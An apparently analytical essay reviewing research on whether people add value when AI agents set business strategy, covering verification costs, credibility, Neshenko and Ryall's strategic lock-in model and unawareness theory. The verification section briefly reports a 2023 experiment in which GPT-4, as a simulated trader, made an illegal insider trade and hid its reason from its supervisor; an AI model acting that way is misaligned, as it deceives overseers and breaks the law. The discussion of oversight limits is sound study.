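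Felin also objects to averaging judges' opinions. Kahneman regarded disagreement between judges as noise, but Felin thinks it may be a sign of value, since a plan that everyone likes has probably occurred to competitors. He cites Gius (2025), who found that polarised ratings from judges were the best predictor of a start-up's success. This finding undermines Felin's case as much as it helps. If disagreement predicts success across many start-ups, an algorithm can use that pattern too. A firm could run 100 differently instructed agents and look closely at the plans on which they disagree most.

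Felin therefore gives a fair reason to expect people to add value now, when a firm needs an unusual plan and its AI tends towards familiar ones. Jessica Hullman cites several studies in which language models' ideas were less novel than people's. Felin's stronger claim, that AI will never be able to do this, rests on his account of how AI works, and the evidence from time-locked models and Bonelli's investors can't establish it. Lakhani hasn't shown that people are unnecessary either, because he asks whether a person with AI decides better than a person alone, which measures what the AI adds rather than what the person adds.

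### Someone has to say what counts as success

Hullman's own argument would hold even if an AI had excellent theories. She expects AI to speed up planning and even to help people put vague goals into words. But firms are still setting their goals while they plan, and they change their minds about what they want as they ask questions and collect information. Hullman concludes that people must stay involved at every key step to confirm that the plan still reflects their goals and commitments.

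Suppose the household-goods agent proposes closing 30 shops in small towns and serving those customers online, which would raise yearly cash flow by $600,000. The owners look at the list of towns and realise that they would give up $1 million a year to stay. They had never considered this before, so the agent's objective didn't include it. The plan would make them $400,000 a year worse off by their own standard, even though the forecast is correct. If an hour's discussion prevents the closures, people contribute $400,000 a year minus the cost of the hour.

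It is unclear whether setting goals is a skill or a right that belongs to the owners. If it is a skill, it consists of working out what the owners would want, and a machine might do that better than a manager. A firm could test this by asking a manager and an agent to predict the owners' choices in 50 new trade-offs. Kahneman expected the machine to win such contests. If setting goals is a skill, Hullman's argument implies that the manager has a role only as long as she predicts better than the agent, or at least catches some of its mistakes.

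If owners have the right to set a firm's goals because the firm is theirs, they keep that role however accurately AI can predict their choices. A waiter who can always predict a regular customer's order still has to let her choose. This version of the argument could hold for as long as firms exist to serve people. But it preserves a role only for the owners, not for a hired strategist whose job is to interpret their wishes. The owners' role may also take very little time if the agent asks them only about unusual trade-offs.

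It is also hard to count the original choice of goal as a contribution. The formula for human contribution compares two results by the owners' standard, and neither result has a value until the first goal sets that standard. Later corrections, like the one about the small towns, can count as contributions.

Mari Sako places the human role even earlier, in framing the problem. Somebody must decide what the project is about and what it should achieve before anyone can search for plans. She accepts that AI can suggest problems but thinks people must choose among them, and that a firm's particular way of framing its problem can give it an advantage. She also separates whether AI can do strategy from whether it should. Few people would find an AI strategist morally repugnant, she observes, but scholars should still ask whether they want one. People will keep the right to set goals only if they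 choose to.

### Checking work that is cheap to produce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, disagree with Felin about what AI will be able to do. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most kinds of work.) They expect agents to form hypotheses, design experiments and take over much of the judgement that economists have reserved for people. In their view, the scarce resource will be verification, which means checking whether an agent did the right thing and taking responsibility for the result.

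Their model assigns two costs to every task:

Cost to automate = H ÷ (K × (A + P))

Cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's own data. In the second formula, w is an expert's pay, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It can afford to check the result when checking it costs less than a fixed budget.

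Suppose an expert earns $2,000 a week and has an experience score of 4, and the budget for checking is $10,000. The results of a price change are visible after a week, so verifying it costs 2,000 × 1 ÷ 4 = $500. A move upmarket takes three years, or 156 weeks, to prove itself, so verifying it costs $78,000. The costs to automate are invented too:

| Task | Cost to automate now | Cost with ten times the computing power | Cost to verify |
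|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly price change | $100 | $10 | $500 |
| Move upmarket | $10,000 | $1,000 | $78,000 |

At present the agent sets prices and people plan the move upmarket, because automating that planning costs more than the expert's $2,000. With ten times the computing power, the agent becomes the cheaper planner, but checking its plan still costs nearly eight times the budget. Catalini and colleagues call this combination the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect more tasks to fall into it, because computing power grows quickly and human experience grows slowly. They also expect firms to use unchecked agents, because the firm receives the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

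Hiring better experts may not help, because their pay can rise faster than their experience. The supply of experts may also shrink. Junior employees learn by doing routine work, which firms automate first, and senior employees turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements.

Catalini and colleagues worry about an agent that scores well on its assigned measure but doesn't do what its owner intended. They cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulated market, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor. The trade would have looked successful to a supervisor who checked only profits.

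However, the model assumes that human checking adds value, so it does not prove it. The model counts agent work that people cannot verify as zero output and assumes that this work also uses up resources. But in the earlier example of 100 product lines, the agent's 90 good plans earned money whether or not anyone checked them.

The value of experience is also doubtful. Catalini and colleagues assume that an experienced person can foresee a result without waiting for it, which is why S reduces the cost to verify. Grove and Meehl found that experience made almost no difference to the accuracy of professionals' predictions. If the same is true of strategy, a veteran who approves the move upmarket is offering an opinion, and the firm will still have to wait three years to learn whether she was right.

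### Would AI checkers remove the bottleneck?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI agents to check other agents' work creates false confidence, because AI systems share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 plans, and an AI checker catches 60% of the mistakes it examines. If shared blind spots didn't matter and the checkers' errors were independent, three checkers would together miss only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the mistakes, leaving fewer than one bad plan in the hundred.

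Now suppose that 5 of the 10 mistakes come from a false belief that all the AI systems share, perhaps because they learned from the same text. No AI checker catches these, however many are added, so about 5.3 bad plans remain. A person who doesn't share the false belief and catches 60% of these five mistakes would correct three of them.

But a firm can also look for shared mistakes without people. It could train an AI checker on customer complaints instead of sales data, or test a plan in two shops before adopting it everywhere. These methods would ease the bottleneck but might not remove it. They would not help much with the move upmarket, since a month-long trial can't show how customers will behave in three years, though human checkers face the same delay.

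Catalini and colleagues also define verification so that it remains human work. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program must pass a fixed test, they count it as execution, which machines can do. People are left with whatever machines cannot yet check, which could become very little without contradicting the model.

People could also keep a role by taking responsibility, because someone has to pay if a plan goes badly wrong and an agent with no money of its own can't. Being liable gives a person a reason to check a plan carefully, although signing off on it does not in itself improve it. But the firm or an insurer can carry the liability instead, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees for agents' work. Their argument strongly supports a role for people wherever people can detect mistakes that machines share. It does not show that people will always be able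 to detect them, and Catalini and colleagues describe the present reliance on human checkers as unstable.

### A strategist must also be believed

As an earlier example showed, a better plan can earn less than a worse one when shop managers are sceptical. Gans models this problem mathematically, building on the work of the economist Eric Van den Steen, who defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that guides a firm's other choices. In the model, a strategist investigates some decisions and announces what the firm will do. Managers then take the announcement into account when making their own decisions.

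Better decisions and better coordination each add to the firm's revenue:

Revenue = value of each choice that suits the market + value of each pair of choices that fit together

The managers aren't certain which choices suit the market, and they may disagree with the strategist even when everyone has the same information. Each manager therefore weighs her own opinion against the benefit of following the announced plan.

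Suppose the strategist of the household-goods chain announces a high-quality product range, and the head of stores must choose a layout. She is 60% sure that a plain warehouse layout suits the market, and the right layout is worth $2 million, so following her own opinion has an expected value of $1.2 million. A layout that matches the new range is worth $3 million, but only if the firm really introduces the range. If she thinks the chance of that is p, matching has an expected value of $3 million × p. She follows the plan if p is above 0.4. (This ignores the small chance that one layout satisfies both aims.)

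The person choosing the layout will match it to the product range a strategist announces if she believes the strategist's announcements half the time, but not if she believes them 30% of the time, however good the analysis behind them. The firm can solve this problem by giving the strategist formal control over the product range, so the person choosing the layout knows the announced range will arrive. Control and credibility can therefore substitute for each other, and Gans finds that control is worth most when credibility is low.

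Gans assumes that AI investigates more cheaply than people and predicts better where data are plentiful, but that people are better at winning agreement where a decision depends on experience and shared culture. His article for *Rotman Management* gives the example of a global retailer. Store managers can see that an AI's stock forecasts work, so they follow them without orders. They would be harder to convince about whether a brand suits a new country's culture, and there a human strategist can use stories and shared experience. On these assumptions, AI needs the least formal authority where it is most capable.

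The human advantage in this model comes from assuming that managers distrust AI strategists. Gans offers no evidence that they do, and he calls his paper a thought experiment and his picture of AI a caricature. In Peck's survey, many executives trusted AI over themselves, which suggests that at least some managers do not share this distrust. The person who wins agreement for a plan also need not be the one who chose it. Gans recommends using people to turn an AI's conclusions into stories that others will accept, and someone could do this well without improving the plan.

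Credibility may still be a large human contribution at present. Gans expects it to shrink as AI systems build up a record of success and explain their reasoning better. It would also shrink if other AI agents carried out the plan, because the strategist would have fewer people to persuade.

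## A model of a market run by AI agents, and what a human intervention does to it

A firm sees only the results of the plans it adopts, so even a strategist whom everyone believes may never learn that a better plan existed. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, by Nataliia Neshenko and Michael Ryall, models this problem mathematically. In the model, every firm in a market lets its own AI agent choose its business model and carries out the choice without question. Neshenko and Ryall prove that these agents eventually forecast the results of their own choices almost perfectly. They argue that the agents may by then have stopped trying new business models, even though better ones remain among their options, and that a person can restart the learning by adding a new option.

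### What an agent has at the start

Each agent begins with three catalogues. The first lists its options, which are all the business models it could choose, including those it could build by combining the resources and activities in its database. This catalogue may have trillions of entries, but it must be finite. The second lists the outcomes the agent can record, such as a price, a market share or a cash flow. The third lists forecasting theories, each of which gives the probability of every outcome for every option. These probabilities may depend on what has happened so far.

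The agent also gives each theory a prior, which is a starting probability that the theory is the true one. The priors are all above zero and add up to 1. Finally, a payoff function gives the cash that each combination of option and outcome brings in. Neshenko and Ryall call these elements together the agent's awareness frame.

The frame consists of the stored catalogues that the deployed software uses. A manager expands it if she permanently adds a type of plan that the agent could not propose before, or a kind of outcome that it could not record, such as regulatory risk. Putting another report into the agent's prompt or supplying more sales figures of the usual kind does not expand the frame.

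New strategies then fall into two classes. The first use of an option is within-frame innovation if the option was in the original catalogue, and frame-expanding innovation if the firm could use it only because someone had enlarged the catalogue. By assumption, the original catalogue contains everything the agent could put together, so anything it invents without help is within-frame. The class depends on what the agent's catalogue contains rather than on how novel the strategy is, so the household-goods chain's rental idea could fall into either class.

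### Learning only from what the firm tries

In every period the agent chooses an option, the firm carries it out, and the agent records the outcome. It then adjusts the weights of its theories by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

New weight of a theory = old weight × probability the theory gave to the outcome ÷ probability the agent gave to the outcome

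Suppose the household-goods agent has four equally weighted theories, which combine two views of its low-price plan (an 80% or a 40% chance of a good year) with two views of its high-quality plan (90% or 30%). The firm runs the low-price plan and has a good year. The two theories that gave this an 80% chance rise from 25% to 33% each, and the other two fall to 17% each. The agent's forecast of another good year with low prices rises from 60% to 67%. Its forecast for the high-quality plan stays at 60%, however many years the firm sells at low prices, because those results leave the two views of high quality equally weighted.

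This happens because the four theories treat the plans separately. A theory could instead connect them, for example by holding that customers who respond strongly to low prices care little about quality. Results from one plan would then change the forecast for the other. The model allows such theories and excludes only direct evidence about options the firm has not tried.

Neshenko and Ryall's agents learn only about the actions they take. Other algorithms also work out what they would have earned from the alternatives, and *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares the two kinds.

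Each agent plans T periods ahead and makes a new plan every period. Looking ahead can make an uncertain option worth trying. Suppose the low-price plan is certain to earn $100,000 a year. The high-quality plan earns either $150,000 or $40,000 a year, with equal chances, and trying it for a year would reveal which. Its expected profit in that first year is $95,000, so an agent that plans one year ahead never tries it. An agent that plans two years ahead expects another $125,000 in the second year, because it would keep the new plan if it earned $150,000 and otherwise go back to the old one. The two-year total is $220,000, compared with $200,000 for staying with low prices, so this agent tries the high-quality plan.

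If the agent thought the chance of success was only 10%, it would have to plan at least 11 years ahead before a trial looked worthwhile. Both calculations ignore the model's discount on future money. Agents therefore stop experimenting when they expect it not to pay. If that expectation is wrong, they may never find out, because only a trial would correct it.

### Forecasts that experience does not contradict

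*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as a situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. The beliefs may be wrong about situations that never arise, but players have no reason to revise them because nothing they observe contradicts them. Nash equilibrium is stricter, since each player's strategy must be the best response to the others' actual strategies.

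Theorem 1 in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* states that a market of AI agents reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. In symbols, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a finite date t₀ such that in every later period t and for every firm i:

1. the chosen option bᵢ,ₜ maximises Vᵢᵀ(b | hᵢ,ₜ)
2. |μ̃ᵢ(A | hᵢ,ₜ) − μᵢ(A | hᵢ,ₜ)| ≤ ε for every event A in the firm's future

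Here hᵢ,ₜ is the firm's history of choices and outcomes, and Vᵢᵀ is the discounted cash flow that the agent forecasts for the next T periods. The agent assigns an event the probability μ̃ᵢ, and μᵢ is the event's true probability, given what all the agents will do. If ε is 0.01 and the agent estimates a 30% chance of a loss next year, the true chance is between 29% and 31%.

The first condition holds from the first day, because the agents always choose the action that is best according to their own forecasts. The substantive part of the theorem is the second condition, that the forecasts become accurate.

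The proof assumes that one theory in each agent's catalogue is true and has a positive weight. Each agent therefore considers possible any run of events that can really happen. The proof then uses a result from Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993), which shows that, under this condition, the forecasts of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule approach the true probabilities along the path that the market takes. The paper applies its approach to competition between producers and to the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

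Suppose the true theory gives a good year an 80% chance, a false theory gives it 50%, and the agent starts out thinking the false one a million times likelier. On average, the agent needs about 72 results to consider the two equally likely. If it had started out thinking the false theory a trillion times likelier, it would need about 143. An enormous catalogue of theories therefore delays learning less than its size might suggest, but if each result takes a year, even 72 results take a human lifetime. Neshenko and Ryall emphasise that a market can settle quickly, but the theorem guarantees only that it will settle at some finite date.

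A false theory can also survive forever if it makes the same predictions as the true one about every option the firm uses. If it is wrong only about the high-quality plan, which the firm never runs, no result will ever count against it. The agent can therefore forecast its own future almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what it could have done instead.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

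The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The numbers of firms, options and outcomes are finite.
- The environment is stable, so the same combination of business models always produces the same probabilities of each outcome.
- Each agent records its own choices and their outcomes.
- Each agent has a finite catalogue of theories, gives every theory some weight, and has a true theory in the catalogue.
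- Each agent updates by Bayes' rule and plans T periods ahead.

Requiring the true theory is demanding because it must correctly predict the firm's results, which depend on what rivals do. The rivals' agents are learning too, so the theory must in effect contain a correct account of how they will learn. Neshenko and Ryall call this assumption "strong and deliberately AI favoring" and note that feedback alone cannot generally produce accurate forecasts without something like it.

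A stable environment also helps the agents forecast, because old results remain a good guide to new ones. In retail, a new technology or a change in taste can make old results useless. But stability makes lock-in more likely. If demand collapsed and the usual plan began to lose money, the agent would lower its forecast for that plan and eventually try another one without human help.

How much the agents can observe also matters. Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* shows that when players see all of each other's moves, their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Those players form beliefs only about what the others will do. The agents in the lock-in model may see only part of what their rivals do, and they also have to learn how the market responds.

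The appendix to the paper adds a limit on the harm from planning only T periods ahead. By an agent's own forecasts, a single change of option could never gain the firm more than:

2 × π̄ × δᵀ⁺¹ ÷ (1 − δ)

Here π̄ is the largest profit or loss possible in one period, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received one period later. If π̄ is $1 million and δ is 0.9, the limit is about $93,000 for an agent that plans 50 years ahead. For one that plans 10 years ahead, it is $6.3 million, which is too high to be reassuring.

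### What the theorem says about lock-in

Agents in the model can get stuck with a poor strategy, but Theorem 1 does not prove that they will. Whether this strategic lock-in happens depends heavily on the agents' starting beliefs. An agent that began with high hopes for every option might try them all, keep the best one and then satisfy both conditions of the theorem. Because the catalogue is finite, the firm must eventually stop trying new options, but it may stop after three or after all of them. Neshenko and Ryall write that the market "probably will" settle long before the options run out, but the theorem does not establish how likely this is.

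An outsider might not notice that a firm has stopped trying new business models. Neshenko and Ryall describe a firm that settles on a single model, which is to research its customers and launch new products, and each launch reliably wins 40% to 60% of the market. The firm looks innovative, and its products are new. Csaszar and colleagues summarise the paper as showing how patterns may arise "in which innovation stops", but this is too broad, since the firm still develops new products.

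Neshenko and Ryall suggest checking, over a period when nobody changes the catalogues, whether forecasts match results, whether the agent chooses the best option by its own forecasts, and whether first uses of an option have become rare. These checks would identify a market that has settled. But an agent could pass them whether it had neglected a better option or had tested everything and kept the best. To tell whether the firm is missing something, somebody would have to try an option that the agent has neglected.

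The mechanism also applies to human decision-makers. Neshenko and Ryall cite research by Repenning and Sterman (2002) on managers who invested too little in improving their processes because, like the agent, they learned only from what they did. Replacing the agent with a manager who learns the same way would not remove the problem.

### Two firms that never try the second option

Neshenko and Ryall illustrate lock-in with a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms produce q₁ and q₂ units. The price is 100 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs 10 to make.

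Each firm has three options. Option 1 is to make 22.5 units, half of what a monopolist would make. Option 2 is to make 30, the quantity that each firm produces in the market's Nash equilibrium. Option 3 is to make 45, which pushes the price down to cost if both firms do it. A firm's profit depends on both choices:

| Firm's own choice | Rival makes 22.5 | Rival makes 30 | Rival makes 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
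| Option 1: make 22.5 | 1,013 | 844 | 506 |
| Option 2: make 30 | 1,125 | 900 | 450 |
| Option 3: make 45 | 1,013 | 675 | 0 |

If both firms use option 1, each earns 1,013. A firm that switched to option 2 alone would earn 1,125.

The agents do not have this table. Each sees only the market price, which the two quantities determine. It records that price correctly nine times in ten, and otherwise records one of the other five possible prices at random.

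Each agent's starting beliefs work like a memory of 24 past periods for each option. For option 1, these imagined periods include ten at a price of 55, ten at 47.5, and one each at 40, 32.5, 25 and 10. These prices average about 47.19, so the expected profit is 22.5 × (47.19 − 10) = 837. The imagined prices for the other two options are lower, which gives expected profits of 778 for option 2 and 534 for option 3.

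Both agents therefore choose option 1. With the recording errors, it earns 958.5 on average, more than the 837 they forecast. The average is below 1,013 because every mistaken price is lower than 55. As real results accumulate, each agent's forecast for option 1 rises towards 958.5, while the forecast for option 2 stays at 778 because neither firm has tried it. The agents therefore see even less reason to try anything else. Yet a firm that switched to option 2 alone would earn 1,080 on average, even with the recording errors.

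The agents have made no agreement, although the high price resembles a cartel's. Each firm keeps its output low because its agent doesn't know that producing more would be more profitable, whereas in the textbook account of collusion, a firm does so because it fears that its rival will punish it for producing more.

The agents could discover this if they knew the price formula. From a price of 55, an agent could infer that its rival was making 22.5 units, and that it could make 30 itself and sell them at 47.5. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of the equilibrium for players who use what they know about one another's payoffs. The agents in the example use no such knowledge, and they treat each option as unrelated to the others.

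### Forcing the second option

The paper does not analyze what would happen if a manager made her agent try option 2, so the following calculation is new. It uses the paper's numbers and average results, and assumes that agents plan one period ahead.

Suppose the market has settled and both agents expect 958.5 from option 1. One firm's manager now overrides her agent and orders option 2, while the rival continues with option 1. The average recorded price is 46, so the firm makes 36 on each unit. After m trials, her agent's forecast is:

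Forecast for option 2 = 30 × (622.5 + 36m) ÷ (24 + m)

The 622.5 comes from the 24 imagined periods, which the agent counts as heavily as real ones. The forecast passes 958.5 when m is about 36, and from then on the agent would choose option 2 without being told to. If the manager stopped intervening after 10 trials, the forecast would be only 867 and the agent would go back to option 1, even though those trials averaged 1,080. If she had intervened at the start, when the agent's forecast for option 1 was only 837, about 6 trials would have been enough.

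The 36 trials take about eight months if each period is a week, but 36 years if each is a year, by which time the manager will have retired. Her firm earns 121.5 more per period from the first trial onwards, so the trials cost it nothing.

The rival's average profit falls from 958.5 to 810. Its agent gradually lowers its forecast for option 1, but 810 is still more than the 778 it forecasts for option 2, so it keeps using option 1. The market settles again with the two firms using different options. By the owners' standard, the manager has contributed 121.5 per period minus the cost of her intervention.

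This success depends on the rival's agent having a low estimate of what option 2 earns. If the estimate had been 850, the agent would eventually have tried option 2. The rival's manager could also order the switch, since it would raise her firm's average profit from 810 to 882. If both firms then stayed with option 2, the first would also earn 882, which is 76.5 less than before anyone intervened.

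A different design could have much the same effect without a manager. Suppose both agents know that each extra unit lowers the price by 1, and use every recorded price to update their forecasts for all three options. On average, both would prefer option 2 after about 15 periods. They would then escape the lock-in and each earn 882 instead of 958.5.

Option 2 was in the catalogue from the beginning, so the manager needs no new theory of the business. She only has to make the agent try something it has neglected, and a rule in the software could do that too. Such a rule would work well with three options, but no firm could try a trillion options for 36 periods each, so it would again face Felin's problem of choosing among combinations. People might be good at that, but the example doesn't test whether they are.

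### Adding an option the agent did not have

Neshenko and Ryall then allow the catalogues to be incomplete. If an outcome occurs that an agent could not previously record, the agent adds it to its catalogue, but only a human manager can add options. Neshenko and Ryall assume that she can do this because people can know that their picture is incomplete. After each addition, the agent extends its theories to cover the new entry, gives them weights and resumes learning.

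This part of the model draws on *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021), which distinguishes learning from discovery. People learn by discarding possibilities, whereas discovery adds possibilities they had not thought of. In one of the paper's examples, an employer can do a job herself or give it to someone else, who she thinks can respond in two ways. She hands it over, and the other person does a third thing she had never considered, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. Now that she knows about this third option, she does the job herself the next time.

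Her first decision was sensible given what she knew, but Schipper argues that it can't be part of an equilibrium, because acting on her understanding of the situation changed that understanding. Equilibrium makes sense only once discovery has stopped. He shows that in any finite game, rational players can reach that point through a process of discovery. Even then, they may understand the game differently, and each may still be unaware of something that another knows.

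In Neshenko and Ryall's model, too, discovery ends before learning settles down. In their benchmark, one manager keeps searching for missing business models. Each period she has a fixed chance of finding one, and her firm tries it. Only finitely many are missing, so with probability 1 her discoveries eventually end, and so do the surprises they cause for other firms. By Theorem 2, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a finite date after which the market is again in an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. The proof applies the reasoning of Theorem 1 to the enlarged catalogues.

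As before, "finite" can mean a very long time. If 1,000 business models are missing and the manager has a 10% chance of finding one each month, the search takes about 10,000 months on average, or more than 800 years. The same reasoning applies to a manager who adds one option and then stops, provided the assumptions still hold. Theorem 3 in the paper addresses whether she would find adding even one option worthwhile.

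The assumptions are harder to satisfy after a human adds a business model that the agents have never seen. Each agent's extended catalogue of theories must again contain a true one, which now has to predict what happens when a firm uses the new business model. Neshenko and Ryall say that the software update that adds this option also supplies the first forecasts for it.

Those first forecasts can determine whether the new option has any effect. Suppose option 2 had been missing from the Cournot catalogue and a manager expands the frame by adding it after the market has settled on option 1. If she gives it the old forecast of 778, her agent ignores it. A single trial with an average result would raise the forecast only to 790, and she would need about 36 trials to end the lock-in, as before. If she gives it a forecast of 1,000, the agent tries it at once and learns that it earns 1,080. Adding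 the option makes a trial possible, but lock-in ends only if the firm tries the option for long enough or the agent starts with a high enough forecast.

Neshenko and Ryall conclude that one well-timed change of frame can lead to an equilibrium that is better for both the firm and society. Theorem 2 allows for this but does not guarantee it, because it does not compare the old state with the new one. The firm may try the new option a few times and then return to where it was, or it may end up worse off. If both Cournot firms move from option 1 to option 2, their combined profit falls from 2,025 to 1,800, leaving out the recording errors. The price falls from 55 to 40, and the benefit to customers (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) rises from 1,013 to 1,800. Customers gain more than the firms' owners lose, so society as a whole is better off.

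## The assumption that people can see what their agents miss

In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, only a person can add an option to an agent's catalogue. Neshenko and Ryall's conclusions about renewal through new business models therefore all depend on people being able to find options that their agents lack. They "give humans the benefit of the doubt and assume that they can", without trying to prove it, and then ask whether people who could nudge an agent out of its status quo would do so. A nudge here is any human intervention that moves an agent off its current course, including adding a plan to its catalogue, and not just the gentle prompt that behavioural economists mean by the word.

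Neshenko and Ryall say that, in their experience, the paper's most controversial assumption is that humans have anything to add. Some colleagues respond with "almost reflexive pushback". Neshenko and Ryall limit the assumption to AI of the present kind, however large or fast it becomes, and leave open whether people have a lasting advantage or machines are only temporarily behind.

### Authority, different knowledge or a unique ability

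The assumption can mean three things. The weakest is that people have the authority to edit the catalogues of plans an agent may propose and outcomes it records. Few would dispute that managers and engineers have this authority in today's firms, but it contributes nothing if they have no plans or outcomes to add.

A stronger version is that people know different things from their agents. In a footnote, Neshenko and Ryall point out that people and AI agents both have finite storage, so a manager can be aware of things her agent is not, even if she has no mental ability that it lacks. At the household-goods chain, she may have heard customers ask whether they could borrow a carpet cleaner, which nobody entered in the database. (The agent will also know a great deal that she doesn't.)

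The strongest version of this assumption is that only people have awareness of unawareness, which means knowing that their picture of the options is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Neshenko and Ryall also include in the term the ability to direct a search towards where that picture fails. They stipulate that humans have this ability and that present AI does not.

Their conclusions need different amounts of human ability:

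| Conclusion | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|
| The market settles (Theorem 1) | Nothing |
| The market settles again after a search for new options (Theorem 2) | Find missing options, even by luck, and have permission to use them |
| A single search is sometimes worth its cost to a manager (Theorem 3) | Expect that a search might find something she can't yet describe |
| Humans have a distinct role | Find useful options that AI would miss, or find them more cheaply |

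In Theorem 2, the manager's discoveries come from a random draw in which every missing business model is equally likely, even though Neshenko and Ryall describe human search as directed and contrast it with random exploration. The theorem would therefore be the same if software made the draw instead of a manager.

Neshenko and Ryall say the manager in Theorem 2 must be aware of her unawareness. If she already knew the missing models, she would enter them all at once, and if she didn't suspect that any were missing, she would have no reason to look. This explains why she searches, but it doesn't rule out an agent that searches because its designers told it to. Theorem 3 would still hold if agents had the same ability, because it only compares what the manager expects from searching with what she expects from not searching. Only the claim that humans have a distinct role depends on people and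 machines differing in this ability.

### Options that nobody has listed

Suppose the chain's agent has three plans in its catalogue, and renting is not among them. The agent then has no probability for renting, and no result from the three plans will create one. This differs from giving renting a zero chance of success, which would mean the agent had considered it and ruled it out. Bayes' rule would never raise that probability, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

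Economists usually describe knowledge with a list of all possible states of the world. In this standard model, a person perceives only a group of states that contains the true one, and she knows a fact if it holds in every state in that group (Rathke 2024, *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*). Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, two of the first economists to study unawareness, proposed that a person is unaware of something when she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

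In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Rustichini proved that the standard model has no room for unawareness under three conditions:

- A person who is unaware of a fact doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- Nobody can know that she is unaware of one particular fact.
- A person who is unaware of a fact is also unaware of being unaware of it.

To prove this, suppose the manager is unaware of renting, and let N be the fact that she is unaware of it. The last condition implies that she is unaware of N, and the first then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know N. But the middle condition implies that nobody ever knows N, so "she doesn't know N" is true in every state. People in the standard model know whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know N, which is a contradiction.

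Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoid the problem by using several lists of states, some more detailed than others. A manager who is unaware that renting is an option reasons with a list that omits it, while her better-informed colleague uses a longer one.

Neshenko and Ryall conclude from this literature that standard probability theory "provably cannot" represent unawareness, and argue that present AI inherits this limitation. Other theorists dispute the claim about probability theory. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) argue that the 1998 theorem does not establish that standard models fail. They distinguish three notions of awareness and see no reason why a standard model couldn't represent two of them. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) shows that slightly weakening one key condition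 is enough to avoid the impossibility result. The theorem therefore holds, but only under conditions that a designer of AI systems need not accept.

The 1998 conditions also allow awareness of unawareness. The manager can't know that she has overlooked renting in particular, but she can still believe that she has overlooked something. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø model such a person. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), their 2013 theory covered only how beliefs change after a discovery, and their 2017 theory added beliefs about future discoveries. In the 2017 theory, a decision-maker assigns both a probability and a value to an outcome she can't describe.

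Suppose the manager is about to try renting in two shops. She thinks there is a 60% chance of a good year, a 30% chance of a poor one and a 10% chance of something she can't describe. During the trial, customers start bringing in their own broken appliances and asking for repairs, which she had never thought of. Karni and Vierø's rule, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old outcomes fixed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives it as

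π₁(E) ÷ π₁(F) = π₀(E) ÷ π₀(F)

where E and F are events she already knew about, π₀ is her probability before the discovery and π₁ her probability after it. If she now gives the repair requests 10% and further surprises 6%, the remaining 84% must still divide two to one, so a good year gets 56% and a poor year 28%. The ratio can change if the discovery also brings ordinary evidence about the old outcomes, for instance if people who want repairs have stopped buying new appliances.

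All of this is arithmetic, so a programmer could give an agent the same entry for "something else" and the same rule for revising it. The agents in the lock-in model already do part of this when they add surprising outcomes to their catalogues. The arithmetic allows for an unknown option but doesn't identify it as renting, so if people have a special ability, it must be knowing where to look for such options.

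### Five gaps between people and AI

Neshenko and Ryall defend the claim that present AI lacks this ability by listing five things that, they say, AI researchers broadly agree people do better: learning continually, learning from few examples, generalising to novel problems, reasoning about causes and forming goals. They argue that these abilities together let a person sense that her picture is incomplete and search for what is missing. The studies they cite for the gaps all date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

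Their evidence on novel problems is the clearest case. They cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test reasoning that doesn't rely on matching patterns from training, and a 2023 study in which AI solved far fewer of its puzzles than people did. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that 1,455 teams competed on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and that the best scored 24%. *Results*, the scoreboard of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs these tests, lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The contest entries ran under different conditions from the commercial models, but there is no longer a large general gap between AI and people on this kind of puzzle.

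The foundation's next test replaced puzzles with small games. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, so they must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model.

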